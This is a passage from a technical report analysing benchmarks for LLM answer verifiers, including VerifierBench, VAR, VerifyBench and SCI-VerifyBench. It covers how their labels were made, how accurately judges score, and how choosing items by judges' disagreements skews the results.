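In the paper's example of a correct response, the reference is 2√2 and the response is √8. The question only asks for a value, so the rule on simplification doesn't apply and the label is "correct".

Two of the patterns seem to conflict. Under one, a response to a question with several parts is correct if it answers every part somewhere in its reasoning, even if it never gathers the answers at the end. Under the other, a response is incorrect if its number of final answers doesn't match the reference. A response that works out all three parts of a question and then restates only the last one seems to fit both. The annotator has to decide what counts as a "final answer", and a verifier can give a different label without having misread anything.

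Liu and colleagues also turned the patterns into 34 templates, from which DeepSeek-V3 wrote synthetic training examples of each kind of mistake. The training set of 96,832 items combines 24,294 of these examples with 18,118 built from rewritten formulas and the 54,420 consensus cases. CompassVerifier was therefore trained on the conventions people used to label the test set, although Liu and colleagues checked that the two sets share no items.

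### An earlier division of labor: VAR

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had combined model and human labels a few months earlier in *xVerify*, but they divided the work differently. Their dataset, Verify Answer for Reasoning (VAR), draws on 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions from 24 sources. They trained the xVerify models on one part and tested them on two others. The test set uses the same sources as the training data, while the "generalization" set uses seven new sources and includes responses from four additional models.

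GPT-4o labeled every selected response twice, with a different prompt each time. In the training set, people rechecked only the mathematics problems and the responses on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed. They labeled every response in the test and generalization sets, for a total of three rounds.

| Part of VAR | Responses before augmentation | Labels from GPT-4o | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
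| Training | 36,941 | Two rounds | Mathematics and disagreements |
| Test | 5,194 | Two rounds | Everything |
| Generalization | 5,366 | Two rounds | Everything |

Chen and colleagues later enlarged all three parts by adding altered copies, such as ones with renumbered multiple-choice options or a formula rewritten in an equivalent form. The parts' final sizes are 43,204, 6,122 and 6,468.

Eight annotators did the human labeling over 15 working days. Six with bachelor's degrees did most of the work, and two with master's degrees took complex cases and settled disagreements. The annotators saw the question, the response, the reference and the range of possible answers. That list doesn't include GPT-4o's verdict, so VAR probably avoids the risk of anchoring in VerifyBench, where people saw a pre-label. Annotators could skip a response in a field they didn't know and leave it to someone better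 qualified.

VAR and VerifierBench would label some identical responses differently. VAR has no invalid label. A response that is cut off is graded on its answer if it has already given a clear one, and is incorrect otherwise. The unfinished answer about molten lead would be incorrect in VAR and invalid in VerifierBench. VAR also requires an exact string match for short answers such as names and dates, so "March 5" would fail against "5 March" if an annotator applied the rule literally. VerifierBench accepts answers with the same meaning unless the question asks for a particular form. On multiple choice, a wrong letter followed by the right content is correct under VAR's rules, because the option's content overrides the letter when they conflict.

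The larger difference is how the builders handled easy cases. Chen and colleagues kept responses on which GPT-4o's two verdicts agreed, and people confirmed or corrected those verdicts. Liu and colleagues removed such cases from VerifierBench. GPT-4o scored 96.4% on VAR's test set and 76.4% on VerifierBench when giving direct verdicts. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, scored 96.9% and 79.8%. The two benchmarks also differ in questions and labeling rules, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a drop of close to 20 points for both models.

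### When judges agree and are wrong

The main objection to consensus labels is that several judges can share a mistake. In VAR, if GPT-4o gave a training response outside mathematics the same wrong label twice, no person ever read it. In VerifierBench, when the three Qwen2.5 judges share a mistake, the builders discard the response, which removes a hard case from the benchmark but does not add a false label. If DeepSeek-V3 makes the same mistake under every prompt, a false label enters CompassVerifier's training data.

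Using several prompts catches verdicts that depend on the wording of the instructions, but not mistakes caused by gaps in the model's knowledge, because the same model is used for every prompt. If DeepSeek-V3 can't identify HOOC–COO⁻ and HC₂O₄⁻ as the same ion, it will probably reject the match each time. Using several prompts also doesn't catch errors caused by faulty references, since all three published prompts tell the model to treat the reference as correct.

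Adding different models helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried only about two effective votes, meaning that their errors overlapped so much that nine verdicts were worth about as much as two independent ones. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula for *n* judges is:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

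When ρ is about 0.44, nine judges have two effective votes and three judges have 1.6. The three Qwen2.5 judges belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so their errors may well overlap more than those of nine frontier models.

Liu and colleagues say that domain experts manually checked 5,000 annotated examples and recorded why the judges had failed. It is unclear from the paper whether these are the roughly 5,000 disputed responses that people labeled for the test set or a separate sample. If they are the disputed responses, the experts checked no consensus labels. If they are a separate sample of the training data, the experts could have measured how often a consensus label was wrong, but Liu and colleagues report no such rate.

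Better evidence comes from an experiment they ran to measure the value of their synthetic data. They trained a 7B verifier with neither the formula examples nor the error-pattern examples. It scored 84.0% on the human-labeled test set, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf model of the same size and family, scored 57.9%. A verifier would be unlikely to improve that much by training on labels that were often wrong. The trained verifier also beat DeepSeek-V3, which produced those labels and scored 79.1%. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned under several prompts to produce the labels but gave a single direct verdict on the test, which helps explain its lower score.

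An average can still hide a consistent mistake on a rare kind of answer. Adding only the examples based on error patterns raised the 7B model's accuracy by 2.4 points, and adding only the rewritten formulas raised it by 2.7. With both, its accuracy reached 87.5%. The gains suggest that some of the consensus labels were wrong or that the judges had agreed on too few responses of the difficult kinds.

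### Scores in 2025 and the direction of the errors

Liu and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for each domain and average the four domains with equal weight. Invalid responses count as incorrect in these results. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations from the paper's figures.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Correct responses rejected (%) | Incorrect or invalid responses accepted (%) |
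|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 42.1 | 57 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.1 | 56.4 | 27 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 59.1 | 51 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 32 | 16 |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8 | 70.4 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 69.8 | 40 | 8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 10 | 10 |

CompassVerifier-32B made about half as many errors as the best general judge, GPT-4.1, and even the 3B version scored 85.0%. Part of its lead may come from training on the benchmark's conventions. But the 32B model also did well on VerifyBench-Hard, which other people labeled under other rules, so familiarity with those conventions can't explain the whole lead. Qwen2.5-7B scored less than the 61% that a verifier would get by rejecting everything, though the comparison is harsh because the model's disagreements helped select the items. CompassVerifier-32B scored lowest on mathematics, at 84.1%, and highest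 on knowledge, at 95.1%.

General models have since reached about the same score as CompassVerifier-32B. *AutoVerifier* reports that, by August 2026, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 90.77% with the benchmark's own prompt. SCI-Verifier-8B scored 93.01% and AutoVerifier itself 93.11%.

Most of the disputed responses turned out to be incorrect, and Liu and colleagues suggest that judges may tend to accept too many answers. Yan and colleagues drew the same conclusion from VerifyBench-Hard. The inference is weaker than it looks because it depends on how many responses in the original pool were incorrect. If 800 of 1,000 responses were incorrect and judges disputed 10% of both the incorrect and the correct ones, the disputes would consist of 80 incorrect responses and 20 correct ones, even though the judges had no bias either way. Liu and colleagues drew heavily on difficult questions and don't report what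 share of the pool was correct.

The published scores allow a more direct check. Accuracy gives the number of errors, and F1 then gives the number of correct responses that the verifier accepted:

true positives = F1 × errors ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

This gives GPT-4o 87 true positives on the 900 mathematics responses and about 530 across all four domains. The test set has 1,092 correct responses, so GPT-4o rejected about 560 of them. It made about 710 errors in all, so it wrongly accepted only about 150 of the 1,725 incorrect or invalid responses.

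On these items, GPT-4o was far too strict, and GPT-4.1 and xVerify-8B were also too strict, but less so. Qwen3-8B was far too lenient and accepted half of the responses it should have rejected. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and they might err differently if they reasoned. Still, the results don't support a general rule that judges are too lenient, and they fit Gupta and Joshi's observation that this tendency has exceptions.

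The strictness is clearest on formulas. By the same calculation, GPT-4o correctly accepted about seven of the 343 formula responses, while CompassVerifier-32B correctly accepted about 86. So GPT-4o rejected at least 79 formulas that people had judged equivalent to the reference.

The responses in the finished test set are 39% correct, 54% incorrect and 7% invalid. This mix doesn't show how lenient judges are, because it reflects the builders' filtering as well as the judges' disagreements. The builders found so many incorrect responses that, to balance the labels, they removed those that closely resembled others, and they don't say how many they removed.

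## Expert labels and labels guaranteed by construction

Two general annotators can make the same mistake, as several models can, for example if neither knows that a systematic name and a common name refer to the same compound. Li and colleagues had people trained in each subject label VerifyBench (AAAI). Xin used rewritten reference answers instead of annotators. Zheng and colleagues used both rewritten answers and human labels in SCI-VerifyBench.

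### Four sciences, labeled by specialists

Li and colleagues report that the 3,989 questions in VerifyBench (AAAI) are split about equally among its four sciences. Team members with academic backgrounds in these subjects selected university-level and national or international competition-level questions by hand. Reviewers at master's or doctoral level then checked each question and its reference answer for ambiguous wording and irrelevant content.

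For each question, two annotators labeled QwQ-32B's single response, and an independent reviewer checked their work. In a second stage, two annotators cross-checked a random sample of 200 responses per subject. Annotators took ambiguous or disputed cases to the team that set the labeling standards, discussed them until they agreed, and added representative cases to the guidelines.

The guidelines differ by subject. In physics, annotators check that units and dimensions are consistent. In biology, they accept technical, everyday and Latin terms as long as the biology is accurate, so "brewer's yeast" could match *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*.

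Labeling a response sometimes takes less expertise than answering the question. One physics question in Li and colleagues' preprint asks for the path of a particle that starts at rest at x = 10 and accelerates at 6 along the x-axis and 4 along the y-axis. The reference answer is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and the response ends with x = (3/2)y + 10. Solving the problem takes some mechanics to find that x = 10 + 3t² and y = 2t² at time *t*. Labeling the response takes only school algebra, because multiplying the reference by 3/2 and moving the constant shows that the two equations match. Expertise matters more for comparisons like the one between the two notations for hydrogen oxalate.

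Li and colleagues report agreement between annotators of 0.88 to 0.92 but don't name the statistic. If it is raw agreement, two annotators gave different labels to roughly one response in ten before disagreements were resolved. If it is a chance-corrected measure such as kappa, they differed less often. VerifyBench, which was labeled by students and graduates, reports no such figure.

### Four test conditions and what verifiers scored

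Li and colleagues tested verifiers on both versions of the task, giving them either the extracted final answer or the whole response. They ran each version with two output limits, 8 tokens and about 4,000 tokens. Every verifier received the prompt designed for xVerify, which may have favored the xVerify models.

The Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer, returned no valid verdict within the 8-token limit. Of the other models, the trained verifier xVerify-9B-C did best. With 8 tokens, it scored 89.1% when it read only the extracted answer and 91.0% when it read the whole response.

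The table shows accuracy when verifiers read the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens. The last row is calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C (trained) | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 90.9 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained) | 76.2 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 77.9 | 89.5 | 54.6 | 86.7 | 82.4 |
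| Qwen3-14B (general) | 85.4 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (general) | 74.7 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 95.9 | 84.7 |
| Accepting every response | 36 | 34 | 45 | 88 | 52 |

Qwen3-14B had a slight lead overall, but xVerify-9B-C did better in chemistry and biology, where equivalent answers vary most in wording. Qwen3-14B also outperformed the larger Qwen3-32B in every subject.

The physics scores look high partly because about 88% of the physics responses are correct. A verifier that accepted all of them would outscore Qwen2.5-7B and nearly match R1-Distill-Verifier. The biology scores are based on fewer responses than the benchmark's description suggests. Every published biology percentage is consistent with a set of 249 responses, and the overall scores can be reproduced only if biology contributes about that many. The overall scores therefore seem to cover about 3,240 responses, not 3,989.

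Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are strict and general models more inclusive. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify model fits this description, accepting only 56% of the correct mathematics responses, compared with 80% for Qwen3-14B. xVerify's acceptance rate implies that about 160 of its 184 mathematics errors were false rejections.

Some of the other recall figures are doubtful. Those for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between the two tables for whole responses. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics hardly changes with the output limit, but its recall falls from 92% with 8 tokens to 48% with 4,000. This would require about 160 more false rejections at the higher limit and almost exactly as many fewer false acceptances, which is unlikely because the paper says the model gives its verdict directly under either limit. A mix-up in the tables is more likely,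 so the accuracy figures are safer to use.

### What physicists found in other benchmarks

Li and colleagues didn't compare their experts' labels with labels from general annotators, so we can't tell from their scores how much expertise improved the benchmark. The best recent evidence that expertise matters comes from Ansari, Sun and colleagues' *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks used to test models. Faculty members and graduate researchers each examined problems from their own subfield. They first checked the question and the reference answer, then decided whether the grader had been right to reject the model's response.

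Three of the benchmarks used questions from exercises and examinations, or questions of similar difficulty. On these, the auditors blamed the grader, the question or the reference in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. In one case, a checker that measures how far two expressions differ gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) when the reference was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, so spotting this error required no expertise in physics.

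Wrong references and missing assumptions are harder to find, because a general annotator who only compares two answers has to trust the reference. A physicist can derive the answer independently. The auditors repaired 29 of the 50 condensed matter theory problems in CMT-Benchmark and dropped one, even though experts had written the problems.

The 148 cases don't show how often graders are wrong in general. On four of the six benchmarks, including the three that the 148 cases come from, the auditors looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They could find false rejections this way but not false acceptances. Anyone building a verifier benchmark would have to check accepted responses too.

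Suitable experts are also hard to find. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a set of research-level problems, because they lacked the people and expertise for the rest, even though their paper has about 50 authors, most of them at Yale. VerifyBench (AAAI) required nearly 12,000 judgments on long responses, counting two labels and a review for each response.

Expertise doesn't settle every disagreement either. A physicist can calculate the size of a numerical error, but how much error the question allows may depend on convention. *AutoVerifier* treats human labels as reflecting implicit assumptions about which answers count as equivalent, and two experts can make different assumptions about the same response.

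### Rewriting the reference answer

Xin borrowed a method from software testing called metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's output changes when its input changes in a known way. Let *g* be a reference answer and *T* a rewrite that preserves its meaning. The rewritten answer *T(g)* must then be correct, so the verifier's verdict can be checked without a human label:

if *V(g, T(g))* = "incorrect", the verdict is a false rejection

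The method also works in reverse. If a rewrite *T′* changes the meaning, *T′(g)* is wrong and any acceptance is a false acceptance.

Suppose the reference is ½, written in the typesetting language LaTeX as \frac{1}{2}. One rewrite adds a period, as a model might at the end of a sentence, but the answer is still one half, so the label is "correct". Xin tested two configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks for plain expressions, and both rejected the version with a period. Another rewrite changes \frac to \dfrac, which only prints the fraction larger. Only the LaTeX configuration accepted this version.

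Xin applied 43 rewrites of this kind, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from three collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. The other 2,000 were synthetic, because only 0.1% of the collected answers used set or interval notation. Besides the two Math-Verify configurations, the audit covered a string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project, which tidies two answers and compares the text, and a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then symbolic algebra. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

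| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted, supported forms only (%) | Equivalent rewrites accepted, all forms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2 | 87 |
| Cascade | 87.3 | 87 |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9 | 80 |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8 | 42 |

The published range of 53.8% to 95.2% counts only the forms that each verifier's developers say it handles. This is fair to the developers, since a tool isn't faulty for failing on sets they never said it could read. But the four verifiers were therefore not scored on the same rewrites, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The last column, calculated from the published rejection rates, covers all 31,266 equivalent rewrites, on which the string normalizer no longer does better than the cascade.

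Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections of supported forms by Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74% of those by its plain-expression configuration. The two configurations gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites, so a researcher who reports using "Math-Verify" without naming the configuration omits a setting that can greatly affect the verdicts.

The cascade instead returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, mostly because it could not parse them. It was right about every equivalent rewrite it judged. In training, a correct response would probably lose its reward whether the verifier rejected it or returned no verdict, but the developer would have to fix the parser rather than the comparison to prevent missing verdicts.

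The cascade also made the audit's clearest false acceptances. It is the numeric checker mentioned earlier, whose relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ lets it accept off-by-one answers once the reference reaches 10,000. It accepted 206 of the 1,287 off-by-one answers (16%), while the other three verifiers accepted none. On a benchmark of school problems with small answers, the cascade's measured false-acceptance rate could have been zero.

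The method still requires some human judgment, because someone has to decide which rewrites preserve the meaning and which forms a verifier should support. For example, Xin treats boxed answers as a matter of specification and doesn't count rejecting them as an error. Three of the verifiers accepted between 0% and 75% of boxed answers. Whether a rewrite is correct can also depend on the question, since 2/4 equals ½ but may be wrong if the task was to simplify.

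### SCI-VerifyBench: real responses and rewritten answers

SCI-VerifyBench contains 2,500 items, 500 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering. In each subject, 350 items are real model responses and 150 are rewritten reference answers. Zheng and colleagues drew the real responses from a pool of more than 100,000 that eight models wrote to over 15,000 questions. For the rewritten answers, they chose 500 questions per subject and had models write five supposedly equivalent versions of each reference answer.

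The rewritten answers needed human labels because models wrote them freely, whereas Xin applied fixed rules. Some of the examples in the prompts aren't equivalent to the original answers. One turns the interval from 0 to 2, which contains infinitely many numbers, into the set {0, 1, 2}. Others replace 80 °C with "ice bath" and an 85% yield with "trace product". Five models screened the results, but Zheng and colleagues discarded a rewrite only if it was clearly invalid and several models agreed.

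Five models then judged both kinds of answer against the references, and Zheng and colleagues kept the answers on which the models disagreed. At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher labeled each item sent for annotation, and a third was added when they differed. Only items on which the experts fully agreed could enter the benchmark. This rule probably removes many wrong labels, but it also removes borderline answers on which competent people differ. Among the remaining items, Zheng and colleagues favored those on which the experts had disagreed with the models.

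Under the labeling standard, two answers are equivalent if each can be transformed into the other. A chemistry example in the paper shows why this isn't always enough. The question gives a molecule's systematic name and asks for its SMILES string, a way of writing a structure as text. One of the rewritten answers is the systematic name. It identifies the right molecule and can be converted into the reference, so it meets the standard, but it only repeats the name given in the question. The paper doesn't give the example's final label.

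Verifiers were much less accurate on the rewritten answers than on the real responses. GPT-5 scored 84.9% on the whole benchmark and 82.6% in mathematics, but less than 50% on rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. If those are the 150 rewritten answers per subject in the benchmark, GPT-5 judged at most 74 of the mathematics ones correctly and must have been right on at least 339 of the 350 real mathematics responses, or 97%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the share of rewritten answers, which is 30%, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that this share matches how often models write such answers.

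### How far constructed labels can be trusted

A label set by construction is certain only if the rewrite is sure to have had its intended effect. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains (2026)* reports a check in which two annotators judged 200 examples that had been altered to be either valid or invalid, without seeing the intended labels. They agreed on 96% of the examples. After settling their differences, they upheld 98% of the intended labels and found four wrong. The verifier under test also made four errors, two false acceptances and two false rejections. When a verifier is about as accurate as the labels, its score against them is little help in telling which verdicts are wrong.

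Rewriting ordinary prose is riskier. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing (2025)* describes tests that flag a model when an edit that should make no difference changes its answer, or when its answers break some other expected relation. Three of the researchers checked 967 flagged cases by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. Some false alarms arose because the question had several right answers. For example, a model asked how David Bowie relates to "Space Oddity" can correctly answer "singer" once and "author" the next time. Adding a period to a fraction doesn't carry this risk, so a method like Xin's suits short mathematical answers better than explanations in biology.

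Even when every label is right, constructed answers may differ from what models write. Xin gave the verifiers short answers, so they never had to find a conclusion among thousands of tokens of reasoning. Each category's weight in the results also depended on how many of its rewrites the audit included, and Xin acknowledges that models don't produce these variants at equal rates. The 53.8% therefore doesn't mean that the plain-expression configuration of Math-Verify would reject almost half of a model's correct responses.

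*HSRM (2026)* offers a rough comparison with real responses. It labeled about 255,000 model solutions using rules, then had a language-model judge review the doubtful labels. The judge changed 7,788 labels (about 3%), 7,650 of them from "incorrect" to "correct". This figure isn't directly comparable with Xin's, because it is a share of all responses, not just the correct ones, and comes from a different set of rules. It also depends on the judge being right. But it suggests that a rule-based checker can wrongly reject far fewer real responses than its failures on constructed variants would imply.

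Constructed answers are also a weaker test of false acceptances. By the published counts, about 41% of the answers that Xin gave each verifier were equivalent rewrites, at least 43% were forms that a verifier may or may not support, and at most 16% had a changed meaning. It is easy to create a wrong answer but harder to create one that resembles a model's own mistake. Three of the four verifiers made no errors on the off-by-one test, so they can tell 57 from 58, but they might still accept a response that finds two of an equation's three solutions, or one that gives the right interval with an endpoint wrongly included.

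## How choosing responses by judges' verdicts changes the scores

Judges' verdicts helped decide which responses entered VerifyBench, VerifyBench-Hard, VerifierBench and SCI-VerifyBench. For the last three, the builders mainly looked for responses on which a panel of judges disagreed. Yan and colleagues call such cases contentious and use them to test whether a verifier stays reliable on difficult ones. They assume that a response that divides one panel will also be hard for other verifiers. Such responses may instead mostly reflect that panel's weaknesses, since at least one member must have misjudged each of them.

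Published scores give some idea of how far each view is right. The calculations below are this report's own and use published figures or, where stated, invented ones.

### A split vote limits the panel's average

VerifyBench-Hard contains only responses on which five judges split three to two. Whichever label people then chose, either three judges were right or two were. If the majority was right on a share *m* of these responses, then:

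panel's mean accuracy = (3*m* + 2(1 − *m*)) ÷ 5 = 0.4 + 0.2*m*

Since *m* lies between 0 and 1, the judges' mean accuracy on their own splits must lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are. If the five judges are equally accurate and make independent errors, *m* equals their accuracy on ordinary responses. Judges that are right 80% of the time would then average 56% on their own splits, and judges that are right 99% of the time would average 59.8%. The better panel makes one-twentieth as many mistakes on ordinary responses but scores less than four points higher on its splits. A panel's low average on its own splits is therefore almost no evidence that the responses are hard.

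The limit applies only to the average. One judge could be right every time if the other four averaged 50% or less.

The five published scores are 54.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, 48.5% for Llama-4-Scout, 62.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, 65.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 71.8% for Qwen3-32B. They average 60.6%, or 3,028 right verdicts out of 5,000. At most 3,000 of the verdicts used for selection could have been right, because each response's human label, even if it is wrong, agrees with either two or three of the five original verdicts. At least 28 of the scored verdicts must therefore differ from those used for selection.

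The real number is probably much higher, because it would be 3,000 only if the majority were right every time. If the majority was right on 70% of the responses, the selection verdicts would average 54%, and the judges would need a net gain of 328 correct verdicts to reach the published scores.

Some of the errors that put responses into the hard set were thus specific to one run. A judge may misread a response once and read it correctly the next time, especially with a different prompt. If Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B had the higher scores that Feng and colleagues measured, the panel could stay within its 60% limit only if the other three judges averaged less than 46%.

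### Panel members lose more than outsiders

If VerifyBench-Hard were equally hard for all judges, those with similar scores on VerifyBench should drop by about the same amount on it. The table pairs each of four panel members with a judge from outside the panel that scored about the same on VerifyBench.

| Verifier | On the selection panel? | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
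| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 95.80 | 71.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.85 | 87.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 94.00 | 65.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 94.00 | 70.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 92.35 | 62.40 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | No | 92.55 | 87.90 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Yes | 90.01 | 48.50 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | No | 90.00 | 84.60 |

In every pair, the judge outside the panel does better on the hard set, by 5 to 36 points. These pairs were picked to illustrate the pattern, so it is fairer to compare all fourteen general judges that scored at least 89% on VerifyBench. The four on the panel averaged 93.0% on VerifyBench and 62.0% on the hard set, a drop of 31 points. The other ten averaged 93.6% and 75.4%, a drop of 18 points.

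As a rough estimate, scores fell by about 18 points for all general judges of that period, and by another 13 for those on the panel that helped choose the responses. The 18 points include the effects of a different mix of answer types and many more incorrect responses. The 13 points may overstate the effect of being on the panel, because the judges outside it include strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

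The difference is smaller among Qwen3 models alone. The two on the panel lost 26 points on average, and the three others lost 22. Either being on the panel lowers a model's score by less than 13 points, or models from the same family share the panel's weaknesses. The set can also be very hard for models outside the panel, such as Microsoft's phi-4, which fell from 89.35% to 56.6%.

### Equal draws from accepted and rejected responses

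A judge's verdicts affected which responses VerifyBench includes, even though the benchmark has no disagreement filter. For each question, Yan and colleagues drew two responses that Llama-3.3-70B had accepted and two that it had rejected. When one group is much smaller than the other, each response in it is more likely to be selected, including any that the judge got wrong.

Suppose 22 models answer a fairly easy question and 18 of them are right. The judge accepts 95% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones. The table shows expected counts, so they include fractions.

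| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, before the draw | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| Rejected, before the draw | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Accepted, among the four drawn | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Rejected, among the four drawn | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Judge's true error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Judge's apparent error rate | 17% | 3% |

The judge wrongly rejects 0.9 of the 18 correct responses, but these make up a fifth of the small rejected group. So after the draw, its false-rejection rate appears to be about 17%, and its false-acceptance rate falls to about 3%. If correct and incorrect responses are weighted equally, its accuracy drops from 92.5% to 90.1%.

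How much the scores change depends on the ratio of accepted to rejected responses, which is 17.5 to 4.5 here, or about 3.9. Choosing responses by verdict multiplies the odds of a false rejection by this ratio and divides the odds of a false acceptance by it. If the judge accepts half the responses, the ratio is 1 and neither rate changes. If only four of the 22 responses are correct, the false-acceptance rate instead rises from 10% to about 25% and the false-rejection rate falls to about 2%.

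The draw can also raise a judge's score. On the easy question, a lenient judge that rejects 1% of correct responses and accepts 20% of incorrect ones would rise from 89.5% to about 95%, because the draw leaves out most of the incorrect responses it accepts.

Llama-3.3-70B scored 83.25% on VerifyBench, nine points below the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B and four below the much smaller Yi-1.5-9B. This is consistent with the draw including an unusually large share of Llama's own errors, but doesn't prove it. Feng and colleagues got 94.8% from the same model on the same benchmark when it could reason before giving its verdict, so the way Yan and colleagues ran it may explain most of the low score. Annotators also saw Llama's verdicts, which would tend to raise its score.

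### What disappears with the consensus

Liu and colleagues discarded the cases on which their small judges all agreed, which also removed any that all the judges got wrong in the same way. This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a panel judges 1,000 responses, and two new verifiers then judge the same ones.

| Panel's verdicts | Responses | Verifier X right | Verifier Y right |
|---|---|---|---|
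| All right | 800 | 800 | 760 |
| Divided | 150 | 100 | 120 |
| All wrong | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy on all responses | | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy on divided responses | | 66.7% | 80.0% |

A benchmark made only of responses on which the judges disagreed ranks verifier Y above verifier X, although X makes fewer than half as many errors overall. The benchmark leaves out the 50 responses that the whole panel misjudged, all of which X judges correctly, and the easy responses, on which Y makes 40 errors.

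When three judges choose between two verdicts and disagree, either one or two of them are right, so their mean accuracy on such responses lies between 33% and 67%. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 scored 57.9%, 57.4% and 63.8% on VerifierBench, an average of 59.7%. The limit is less strict for VerifierBench than for VerifyBench-Hard because Math-Verify also voted on some mathematics responses, and judges could disagree over whether a response was incorrect or invalid, a difference that doesn't affect the main scores.

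Two later models that were not on the panel did little better, with Qwen3-8B scoring 59.1% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 61.0%. VerifierBench was hard for many judges that gave an immediate verdict, so the panel's low scores don't show that it was at a special disadvantage.

Another filter then usually sent a response to the annotators only if DeepSeek-V3's verdict on it changed with the prompt. If DeepSeek-V3 gave opposite verdicts under two prompts, exactly one was right, so its average over those prompts would be 50%. It scored 79.1% in the final test, where it had a different prompt and could not reason before answering. Part of the difference may be because some of the earlier disagreements were between "incorrect" and "invalid". The rest suggests that the filter, as with VerifyBench-Hard, partly selected for unstable verdicts.

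For SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues favored responses on which experts disagreed with the models. This selects directly for model errors, so it could lower the panel's scores more than selecting only for divided votes would.

### Judges share many of their mistakes

Judges' errors overlap a great deal, so a response that divides one panel is likely to be harder than usual for a judge outside it. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine judges provide about two effective votes, a result Gupta and Joshi cite in their October 2026 survey. The nine models came from seven developers and included DeepSeek-V3 and two members of the VerifyBench-Hard panel, Qwen3-32B and Llama-4-Scout.

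Kohli gave nine judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

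The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. A benchmark builder who discarded every item on which this panel agreed would lose 29 items that all nine judges got wrong.

Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, had little effect on the number of effective votes. Letting the judges reason first reduced it to 1.94. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, it was 1.99. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, so mixing developers would not solve the problem.

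Comparing an answer with a reference is a different task and usually has a clearer right answer, so the exact figures may not apply to it. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

Overlapping errors support the builders' view that responses that divide one panel will be difficult for other judges. They also mean that selection can lower the score of a judge that wasn't used to select the responses. In the equal-draw example, suppose a second judge also rejects 5% of correct responses, including half of those the first judge wrongly rejected. After the draw, its false-rejection rate appears to be about 11%. A verifier that also starts at 5%, but whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's, would stay at 5%. Selection by general judges may therefore raise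 trained and rule-based verifiers in the ranking, if they make different kinds of errors from the general judges.

### Why CompassVerifier and DeepSeek-V3 change places

CompassVerifier-32B scores well above DeepSeek-V3 on VerifierBench but below it on VerifyBench. Possible reasons include how the responses were selected, CompassVerifier's training data and the prompts.

| Benchmark and source of the scores | CompassVerifier-32B (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | CompassVerifier's lead (points) |
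|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues | 92.55 | 94.75 | −2.2 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues | 87.90 | 79.70 | 8.2 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, Liu and colleagues, their own prompt | 89.7 | 81.8 | 7.9 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, Liu and colleagues, VerifyBench's prompt | 86.8 | 78.6 | 8.2 |
| VerifierBench, Liu and colleagues | 90.8 | 79.1 | 11.7 |

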